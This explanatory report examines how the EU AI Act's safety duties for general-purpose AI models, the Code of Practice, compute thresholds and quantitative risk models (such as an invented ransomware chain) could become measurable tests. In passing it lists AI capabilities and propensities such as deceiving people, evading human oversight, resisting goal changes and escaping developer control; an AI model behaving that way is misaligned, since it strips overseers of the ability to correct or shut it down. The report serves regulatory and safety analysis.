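# Turning legal safety duties for general-purpose AI models into measurable tests

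## What the law requires, and who has to show it

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. One chapter concerns general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and can be built into many different products. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were leading examples when that chapter began to apply in August 2025. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers.

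The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official online edition of the text, lists the basic documents that providers must produce: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two. Providers of the most advanced models also have safety duties, because those models may pose a systemic risk. This is roughly a risk specific to such models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. These providers must test the model, judge its risks and reduce them, but the Act sets no particular test or pass mark.

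The Act sets the duty, and the General-Purpose AI *Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to meet it. A provider that follows the Code writes a Framework, its general account of how it assesses and limits systemic risk across its models. For each model, it then writes a Model Report, which gives the AI Office the results and the reasons for release. The supporting evidence consists of test scores, transcripts, incident records and expert judgement. At each step from the Act down to the evidence, someone, usually the provider, has to fill in what the previous step left open.

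### Four duties without a number

Article 55(1) sets out four safety duties, each with a standard expressed in words (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The table shows that wording beside the most concrete figures in the Code.

| Duty | Standard in Article 55(1) | Figures in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art" | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
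| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | "possible systemic risks at Union level" | An updated report at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| Track, document and report serious incidents | "without undue delay" | A first report within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Defence against attackers comparable to about ten professionals with up to EUR 1 million |

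Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, for instance with prompts designed to get around its refusals. Article 55 does not specify how many attempts are enough or how many may succeed.

Most of the Code's figures concern timing and documentation, and incident reporting is the clearest example. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental-rights law. The clock starts when the provider learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. It is easy to check whether a report met its deadline, but the deadline depends on questions such as whether the model "directly or indirectly" led to a death, which are much harder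 to answer.

Cybersecurity is a partial exception. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to withstand, and the Code's glossary describes one such group in detail: outsiders roughly equal to ten experienced professionals, working for several months on a budget of up to EUR 1 million, with attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. A security team can practise defending against such a group. The Code has no comparable description of how much help with, for example, a biological weapon would be too much.

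### What signing the Code does, and what it leaves to prove

The Code exists because the Act is deliberately broad. In *From Code to Compliance*, a brief written with Lisa Soder for the think tank Interface, Prović (2025) writes that specific rules go out of date before anyone can apply them, while vague ones leave companies unsure what is required. Europe usually addresses this with a detailed technical standard, but those can take years to write, so thirteen independent experts drafted the Code in eleven months, with contributions from more than 1,000 participants in industry, academia, civil society and government. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for providers of general-purpose models generally. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the groups that wrote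 it.

The Code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Mistral were among the early signatories. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to argue that it complies with the Act, but according to the Code's statement of objectives, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Unlike a signatory to the Code, a provider that followed a harmonised standard (a European technical standard with special legal status) would be presumed to meet the duties the standard covers.

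A provider that follows neither the Code nor a harmonised standard must, under Article 55(2), demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. Article 55 doesn't list what would be adequate. Such a provider could presumably submit its own safety policy, but it would have to defend the policy's design as well as the results. Prović expects that other routes may face greater scrutiny and that most providers will therefore follow the Code. She works at the AI Office, so her expectation is informed, but the brief gives her personal views and not the Commission's position.

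Either way, it falls to the provider to produce the case for its own model.

### The vocabulary of testing

Five terms recur in almost every argument about these duties, and a driver is enough to explain them.

A *capability* is something a model can do, even if it never does it. A *propensity* is something a model tends to do, just as some capable drivers speed whenever they are late. An *affordance* is something a model's tools and setting let it do, just as a set of keys lets a driver take a lorry out. A *model evaluation* is any test of a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule.

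The *Code of Practice* lists what these terms cover. Capabilities include attacking computer systems, deceiving people, evading human oversight and automating AI research. Propensities include inventing facts, resisting changes to goals and colluding with other models. Affordances and related conditions include access to tools, the number of users, and how easily an outsider can remove a model's safeguards. The methods on offer include benchmarks; red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its failures; and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

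Signatories must define risk tiers, the levels that trigger safeguards or a halt, in terms of what a model can do (its capabilities). They may also include what it tends to do (its propensities). A model that can write working attack code but nearly always refuses still has the capability. Its refusals count as a safeguard, and if the provider relies on them to justify release, it must test how well they withstand attempts to bypass them.

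### Framework, cycle and Model Report

The Framework comes before any particular release. A provider must complete and approve it within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in the systemic-risk class, and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. In the Framework the provider sets out:

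- the points during development at which it will run extra tests;
- its risk tiers and the safeguards that belong to each;
- a forecast of when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far;
- who in the company answers for what.

Model assessment then follows a cycle that starts with identifying risks. For example, the provider of a hypothetical model that is unusually good at finding software flaws would compile its own list of risks and add four that the Code specifies for every provider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it would write scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to shut down a hospital network.

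The provider next analyses the risk. It gathers information that does not depend on this model, for example from incident databases or expert interviews. It also runs evaluations, works out how the model's abilities could lead to harm, and estimates how probable and severe that harm is. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable by comparing its findings with its tiers, keeping a safety margin for error and later change.

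If the answer is no, the provider has to hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and go through identification, analysis and decision again. For the imaginary model, the safeguards might be filtering its output or limiting access to vetted security firms. The provider must complete this full cycle before release. Afterwards, it keeps monitoring the model and runs lighter tests at the points named in its Framework. It repeats the full cycle if something undermines the original case, such as a serious incident or a new set of tools.

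The provider reports the outcome to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report consists mainly of a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes all relevant evaluation results, how the provider ran and scored the tests, how hard it tried to bring out the model's full abilities, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office must have access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it has already sent an interim version with the justification. The Code has no step at which the AI Office approves a release. The public sees only summaries of the Framework and the Model Report, and only so far as publication is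 necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

### Dates, powers and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The enforcement powers apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

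Under Article 91, the Commission may request a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). Under Article 92, the AI Office may test the model itself if the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this testing. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*, it may also request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

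According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, the Commission may request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the clause oddly omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can still request mitigation of a systemic risk, but only where an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It may also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn or recalled, where "necessary and appropriate". On this wording, the Commission can request that a model be made safer only after the regulator, or an expert it has appointed, has tested it.

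The European Commission can impose fines without that step. Under *Article 101*, it may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, fails to answer a request for information or answers it misleadingly, ignores a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for providers with turnover above EUR 500 million, and a provider with turnover of EUR 10 billion could be fined up to EUR 300 million. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount, which is one advantage of signing.

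In July 2026, days before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI", the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It changed little for models. Article 55, the powers in Articles 91 to 93, the fines and the dates remain the same, but the Commission can no longer approve a code through a formal legal act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The legislators' stated reason is that such codes have "limited legal effect". Articles 53 and 55 still refer to an "approved" code, but the amendment's recitals allow providers to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate.

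The omnibus also gave the AI Office wider powers over many AI systems that a provider builds on its own model. If a company sells both a model and a chatbot based on it, the AI Office can therefore supervise the company under two sets of rules.

### Words that still need a scale

The AI Office can now demand the evidence, repeat the tests and propose a fine, but the legal texts do not set a measurable standard for what the evidence must show. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, without saying how much is enough. A risk is "acceptable" if it meets criteria that the provider has written and justified in its own Framework. The legal definition of systemic risk uses the word "significant", and the Code's description of cyber offence includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry"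 for malicious actors, but neither gives a figure.

Suppose two testers give the same model the same hundred hacking tasks, and both find that it solves forty. One uses a Framework that sets the critical tier at thirty and the other uses a Framework that sets it at sixty, so they reach opposite conclusions about whether the model has reached that tier. A third tester, who allowed the model more time and better tools, might have counted seventy. Article 55 will require different things of different providers unless "appropriate", "acceptable" and "significant" come to mean something that competent testers, working independently, would measure in much the same way.

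## Which risks count as systemic

Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate covers only systemic risks, so the definition of "systemic risk" determines what a provider has to test for. The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has three conditions. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, because of either its reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the provider through the companies that build on its model to the people who use their products.

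### What would show that each condition holds

To show that a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, a tester needs to compare at least two models, one at the frontier and one some way behind it. If both give a novice the same help with writing a fraudulent email, the risk from such emails is not specific to the frontier. If only the stronger model can break into a well-defended company network unaided, the risk of that kind of attack probably is.

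The word "specific" could still mean either that weaker models do not pose the risk at all or only that the risk grows as models improve. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, supports the looser reading, because it describes systemic risks as increasing with capability and reach. The chairs of the *Code of Practice* favour the stricter reading and want the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

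Significant impact is easiest to observe when it comes from a model's reach, because users can be counted. Annex XIII, the Act's list of criteria for designating models, presumes a high impact once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That figure helps to classify a model but is of little use for assessing any particular risk. When the impact comes from harm, most of the harms have not happened yet, and the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" allows a forecast instead of an observation. The definition doesn't specify whether, say, a week's disruption at three hospitals would count as significant.

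To test for spread across the value chain, a tester could take a prompt that defeats a model's refusals and try it on twenty products built on that model. If it works on most of them, those products share the model's weakness. But the definition is about how a risk's impact spreads, which can differ from how the weakness spreads. The effects of a biological attack, for example, would spread by infection, not through companies that had licensed a model. The Code still treats biological attacks as a systemic risk, presumably because every product built on the model could offer the same help to the next attacker.

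### A comparison with the most advanced models

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, so the threshold changes as those models advance. The European Commission says in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it has no fixed level of capabilities in mind and expects the level to change over time. The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act.

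Because the definition compares models with the "most advanced" ones, a model that would have met it if released in January may not meet it if released in December, although it could do just as much damage to a hospital's network. The definition also doesn't specify how many models belong to the "most advanced" group, or whether a model qualifies if it matches the leaders in biology but trails them in programming. Article 51 calls for "indicators and benchmarks" to settle such questions, and the Commission can add them by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

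For now, the working test is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The deadline can fall before training begins, since companies plan large training runs well ahead.

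The European Commission gives a simple approximation for large language models of a common design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. An imaginary model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need:

6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

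That is 10 per cent below the threshold. A provider can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The training run would take about 26 days on 10,000 chips that each peak at 989 trillion operations a second and run at 40 per cent of that speed.

The count also includes later fine-tuning and the computation used to generate non-public training data, even if the provider discards most of that data. If those steps add 1.5 × 10^24 operations, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the model exceeds the threshold. However, the Guidelines accept estimates that are, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider could in good faith estimate 8.1 × 10^24 for the same model and conclude that it did not need to notify.

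### Why compute is a poor proxy, and why the number has not moved

Compute is useful as a legal trigger because a provider can estimate it before the model exists, and because it combines the size of the model and the quantity of data in one number. The European Commission's *Recital 111* nevertheless calls it only one of the relevant approximations of capability, and says that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve.

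Before the duties applied, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine compute thresholds. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one. Under the Guidelines, the smaller model's total need not include the compute used to train the larger one, so it can acquire much of the larger model's ability while staying well below 10^25 operations. A threshold can also capture a mediocre model, since a company can use 10^25 operations to train one.

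The Act allows for correction when the threshold misclassifies a model. If a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities or impact, the Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. The criteria for designation, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the compute used. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is not among the most advanced, for example by submitting actual or forecast benchmark results. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. In the European Commission's view, the provider cannot rely on safeguards to make this argument, since a model that is acceptable only because of its mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep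 assessing.

Case-by-case remedies are practical only if few models cross the threshold. In July 2025, the chairs of the *Code of Practice* wrote that they had drafted its safety chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold might soon fail to single out the most advanced models, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. One provider can have a dozen models, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but hundreds of models would be hard to reconcile with a definition based on the "most advanced". The chairs suggested raising the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, and exploring thresholds based on capability.

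Industry has also pressed for a higher threshold. When the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, the technology lobby group CCIA complained that the proposal had missed the chance to raise an "outdated compute threshold" (Euronews, 2025). An internal Commission note from early 2026 made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected in April that tens of models would pass the threshold within months, and noted that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The consolidated text of the Act dated 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25.

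A higher threshold would reduce the overcount but would still miss small models with strong abilities. Only a capability test could identify those models, and it would need agreed benchmarks, which the Act calls for but does not yet have.

### Two routes to a list of risks

Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, a signatory to the *Code of Practice* has to use two methods to list the risks it will assess.

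One way to identify systemic risks is a structured search. The provider starts from five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives many examples to draw on, from major accidents and loss of privacy to concentration of power and harm to animals. The provider must also consider incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and warnings from the AI Office or the scientific panel.

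The provider then checks each candidate against the three conditions of the legal definition, which the Code calls "essential characteristics". It also considers six "contributing characteristics", including how quickly the harm could occur, whether it could be reversed, whether it could set off other harms, and whether a few people could cause a great deal of it. The provider also examines possible sources of the risk, such as the model's ability to deceive, its tendency to resist changes to its goals, or its access to physical systems.

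The Code does not specify how much weight each characteristic carries or how many risks a search should produce, so two providers with near-identical models could follow the process conscientiously and produce different lists. When in doubt, providers are to interpret these provisions in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm, but they have to judge that probability and severity themselves.

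Under the other route, every signatory must assess four specified systemic risks, whether or not it thinks they meet the legal conditions. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks include accidents as well as attacks. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

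The AI Office can check a Model Report against the specified list, so it can easily see if the report omits cyber offence. Discrimination is not on the list, so if a report omits it, the AI Office has to reconstruct the provider's reasoning before it can object.

### A dangerous model that may not be general-purpose

The definition of systemic risk covers only general-purpose models, but specialised models can be dangerous too. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional shape or its biological function, and the model fills in the rest. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the two larger versions only through an interface with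 safety filters.

The abilities that help design a vaccine might also help design a pathogen. Qureshi and colleagues divided a biological attack into seven steps, from intention to release, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, production and weaponisation. They describe these judgements as subjective and did not measure whether anyone performs the steps better with the model. They also cite researchers who think that today's biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk. The paper therefore gives a reason to assess ESM3 but does not show that it is dangerous.

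The Act may not oblige anyone to make that assessment. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but the Act does not specify whether many tasks within biology are enough. Recital 98 suggests that they might be, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training as general. Recital 99 suggests that they might not be, since its examples are models that produce text, audio, images or video. The European Commission's indicative test requires more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, or to produce images or video from text, whereas ESM3 produces proteins. Under the Guidelines, models of weather patterns or physical systems, for example, fall outside the rules if they can do only a narrow set of tasks.

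ESM3's position may be even weaker on compute. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest version, ten times the indicative figure. But they also report 771 billion training tokens, and with 1.4 billion parameters, the Commission's approximation gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. The model would have had to go through its data about 165 times to reach the higher number. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would have needed between two and three passes, so the reported figure probably belongs to that one. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, fails both parts of the Commission's test.

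Two provisions could bring a biological model such as ESM3 under the Act's systemic-risk duties. Under the Guidelines, a model that misses the indicative test may, exceptionally, still be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The Commission could then designate it as posing systemic risk even if its training compute is far below 10^25 FLOP, and Annex XIII mentions biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. But the Commission can designate only models that already count as general-purpose. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present, and they seem to be right on the legal point. A company would have no duty under Article 55 to test a pathogen-design tool, however capable, if the tool did little else.

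### A harm that weaker models also cause

The condition that a systemic risk be specific to frontier models excludes harms that less advanced models can also cause. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object that discrimination, invented facts and large-scale manipulation can arise from many kinds of model and still cause widespread disruption. They see no clear reason to call these harms systemic only when they come from the most advanced models.

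Sexual images of real people made without their consent show how the two readings of "specific" differ. The Code lists them among its examples for the structured search. Their reach and spread are easy to show, and Hacker and colleagues point to the chatbot Grok, which produced such images at scale on the social network X. But older and smaller image generators can make them too, so on the strict reading a provider can drop this risk from its list, however many victims there are. On the looser reading, the provider has to show whether a better model makes the harm worse, for instance by making the images more convincing or reducing the skill needed to produce them, and a tester could measure that.

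Manipulation raises the same problem, but the Code lists it as one of the four specified risks, so a signatory has to assess it even if a much weaker model is nearly as persuasive.

The narrow definition has some merit, because other EU and national laws deal with discrimination and illegal images, and a duty to test for every harm that any model can cause would spread a provider's effort thinly. But the narrowness is a drawback when harm depends on how many people use a model rather than on how capable it is.

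### "Systemic" in finance and platform law

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it means something else. Hacker and colleagues quote the EU regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board after the 2008 crisis. The regulation defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the internal market and the real economy. This kind of risk depends on how the parts of the system interact, so a modest-sized bank can start a chain of failures if enough other banks have lent to it.

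The financial definition of systemic risk would cover different AI cases from the AI Act's definition. Suppose forty banks assess loans with similar mid-range models, and all the models misjudge the same kind of borrower in the same month. A financial regulator would recognise this as a systemic risk, but it probably wouldn't count as one under the AI Act, because it could happen without any of the models being near the frontier.

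The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses "systemic" in yet another way. It lists systemic risks, including illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and minors, but gives no general definition. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess these risks and are subject to the law's strictest duties. This threshold measures reach directly, regardless of how sophisticated a service's software is.

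Hacker and colleagues think that the platform law identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. Their account of how societies come to harm is more convincing. The AI Act's version is still more practical for testing before release, because a provider can examine its own model's capabilities but cannot run the institutions, such as banks, that might use it.

### Laws that put a number on harm

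Two American states have tried to set numerical thresholds for harm. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

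New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, so the figure of 100 may no longer apply.

A numerical threshold reduces disagreement about whether a harm is large enough to count. Two assessors who both expect an attack to injure about 200 people will agree that it is large enough for California's definition, but they might never agree on whether it has a "significant impact on the Union market". The threshold also makes it harder to redefine the harm after the event.

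California's definition leaves other questions open. It sets no probability threshold for a "foreseeable and material" risk, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths might or might not qualify. It is also unclear whether a model would "materially contribute" to an attack if it helped with one step and the attackers managed the rest without it. The single-incident rule is hard to apply to a fraud that took $2,000 from each of a million people, because the result would depend on whether the $2 billion loss counted as one incident or a million. A campaign that used a model to swing an election might injure nobody and destroy no property, so it would fall outside the definition, although harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that every signatory to the EU Code must assess.

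Tests of a model also do not measure harm in deaths or dollars. A provider may know that its model answers 40 per cent of a set of hard virology questions. To say whether that puts more than 50 people at risk, or whether the impact is "significant", the provider has to work out who would use the answers, what else they would need and how often they would fail.

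## Risk models: from a harm to measurable steps

Risk modelling addresses those questions one at a time. The glossary of the *Code of Practice* defines systemic risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk from an AI model might materialise. Many people call this threat modelling, but the Code does not use that term because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

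A risk model is a diagram or a calculation, not an AI model, and the Code distinguishes it from scenarios, evaluations and estimates. A scenario is a short account of how harm could happen, such as a criminal gang using an AI model to break into a company's network, encrypt its files and demand a ransom. The risk model divides that scenario into steps and sets out what each step depends on. An evaluation tests something relevant to one of the steps, such as how often the AI model can break into a server. An estimate is the resulting statement of how probable and severe the harm is. A provider can build a useful risk model before it has numbers for any of the steps.

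### How the Code connects the pieces

Measure 2.2 covers the scenarios and leaves their number and level of detail largely to the provider. Measure 3.1 covers the information that doesn't depend on the provider's own model. For the ransomware scenario, this could include how many gangs exist, how often they attack, what their victims lose and how other models already help them.

The provider must use this information when designing the evaluations in Measure 3.2. Measure 3.3 then requires a risk model that builds on the scenarios and accounts for everything gathered so far, including the test results. The provider uses this risk model to estimate probability and severity under Measure 3.4.

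Doing this in strict order would be awkward, because a provider can't tell which tests to run until it knows which steps matter. Under the Code, the parts of the analysis may overlap and may need repeating. A sensible provider would sketch the pathway first, test the most important steps and then use the results to update the risk model. Several AI companies already map pathways to harm so that they can design targeted evaluations, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

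### A ransomware chain in numbers

Suppose 200 gangs each attack 50 companies a year, for a total of 10,000 attempts. For an attempt to succeed, the gang has to complete four steps. All the numbers are invented, and each percentage is the chance of completing a step after completing the earlier ones.

| Step | Chance without the AI model | Chance with it | Effect on baseline harm if the step never failed |
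|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 20% | 60% | × 5 |
| Gain administrator rights | 50% | 50% | × 2 |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 50% | × 2 |
| Encrypt the files and the backups | 40% | 40% | × 2.5 |
| All four steps | 2% | 6% | |

If each successful attack costs the victim €250,000, the expected harm without the AI model is:

200 gangs × 50 attempts × 0.02 × €250,000 = €50 million a year

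Now suppose that the AI model raises the chance of getting into the network from 20 to 60 per cent and changes nothing else:

200 gangs × 50 attempts × 0.06 × €250,000 = €150 million a year

The difference of €100 million is the marginal risk, the harm that the AI model adds to what would have happened anyway.

The last column of the table shows where to test. Gangs fail most often at getting in, so help with that step could multiply the harm by up to five. An AI model that enabled gangs to always succeed at spreading through a network would only double it. A provider that can run only one thorough evaluation should test whether its model helps people get in. This assumes that an AI model can affect that step. If gangs mostly got in by bribing employees, a hacking test would measure little of the risk.

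The step most worth testing also changes as models improve. Once gangs get in 60 per cent of the time, they fail most often at encrypting the files and backups, so the provider should test that step next.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event and follows its possible consequences forwards. Given the frequency of that event and the probability of each branch, it gives a frequency for every outcome. In the example without the AI model, 10,000 attempts lead to 2,000 break-ins. In 1,000 of those the gang gains administrator rights, in 500 it spreads to other machines, and in 200 it encrypts the files. The tree also shows 300 attacks a year in which the gang spreads through the network but fails to encrypt anything. The gang might still steal and sell data in these attacks, and the €50 million does not include that harm.

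A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes. It needs the probability of each basic cause and a rule for combining them, and it gives the probability of the harm and shows which combinations of causes produce it. If the attacker needs every cause, the probabilities multiply. If any one of several causes is enough, the calculation runs through the chance that they all fail. Suppose a gang can get in by tricking an employee with an email, which works 12 per cent of the time, or by exploiting a flaw in software that faces the internet, which works 9 per cent of the time. If it tries both and the two are independent, its chance of getting in is:

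1 − (0.88 × 0.91) ≈ 0.20

Raising the second route to 55 per cent gives 1 − (0.88 × 0.45) ≈ 0.60, the figure in the table. The provider can now run a much narrower test of whether its model helps people exploit flaws in internet-facing software.

Some attackers can try only one route, because a failed attempt would expose them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI have a separate rule for this case in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

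### Bayesian networks

Success at different steps often depends on the same factor, such as the attacker's skill, and multiplying the average chances can then give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose half the attempts come from skilled gangs, with chances of 30, 70, 70 and 60 per cent at the four steps, and half from unskilled gangs, with chances of 10, 30, 30 and 20 per cent. The averages are 20, 50, 50 and 40 per cent, and multiplying them gives 2 per cent again. But the skilled gangs succeed in 8.8 per cent of their attempts and the unskilled in about 0.2 per cent, so the overall success rate is 4.5 per cent. Expected harm would be €112.5 million, more than twice the original figure.

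A Bayesian network handles this by representing the shared cause explicitly. It is a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which the probability of each event depends on the events whose arrows lead to it. From the diagram and these conditional probabilities, it gives a probability for any event and revises it when new evidence arrives, such as a better benchmark score. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) applies the method to AI-assisted phishing, turning verbal descriptions of the threat into variables with numbers.

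### Asking experts, then drawing at random

Many of these probabilities aren't in any data set, so experts have to estimate them. Structured elicitation collects their estimates in a way that limits overconfidence and deference to the most vocal expert. In the IDEA protocol, which SaferAI uses, each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts then discuss their reasons and privately revise their answers. The method requires a precise question, background data and experts with enough time, and it produces a range from each expert for each number.

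Monte Carlo simulation uses those ranges to calculate a range of possible harms. A computer draws one value at random from each range, calculates the harm and repeats the process thousands of times. In the ransomware example, one draw might give a 12 per cent chance of getting in and a loss of €180,000 per attack, for a total of €21.6 million. Another might give 30 per cent and €600,000, for a total of €180 million. A provider can use the spread of results to estimate, say, the chance that losses exceed €100 million. SaferAI takes all the values in a draw from the same expert, so that each result reflects one person's view of the whole attack.

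### SaferAI's nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. It groups attackers into five levels by their resources. The third level almost exactly matches the group of ten professionals in the Code's security rules.

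Like the ransomware example, each risk model has a number of attackers, a number of attempts per year, a chain of steps and a loss in dollars. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under fourteen objectives. The researchers estimated a baseline from incident reports and other data, most of which date from before criminals made much use of AI.

The researchers then had to connect these steps to tests of AI models. They chose Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. No data link a score on either benchmark to the chance of a real break-in, so the researchers relied on expert estimates. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each task, they asked the experts to imagine an AI that could reliably solve everything up to that difficulty but usually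 failed at anything harder. The experts then estimated the chance that a given type of attacker would succeed at a given step with that AI's help.

Five answers give five points on a curve from benchmark performance to probability. When a new AI model comes out, anyone can find its position on the curve without consulting the experts again. But getting the initial estimates takes time and money. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to make fifty estimates in each round. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to SaferAI's summary of the work, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different security specialists and had one human expert check its answers.

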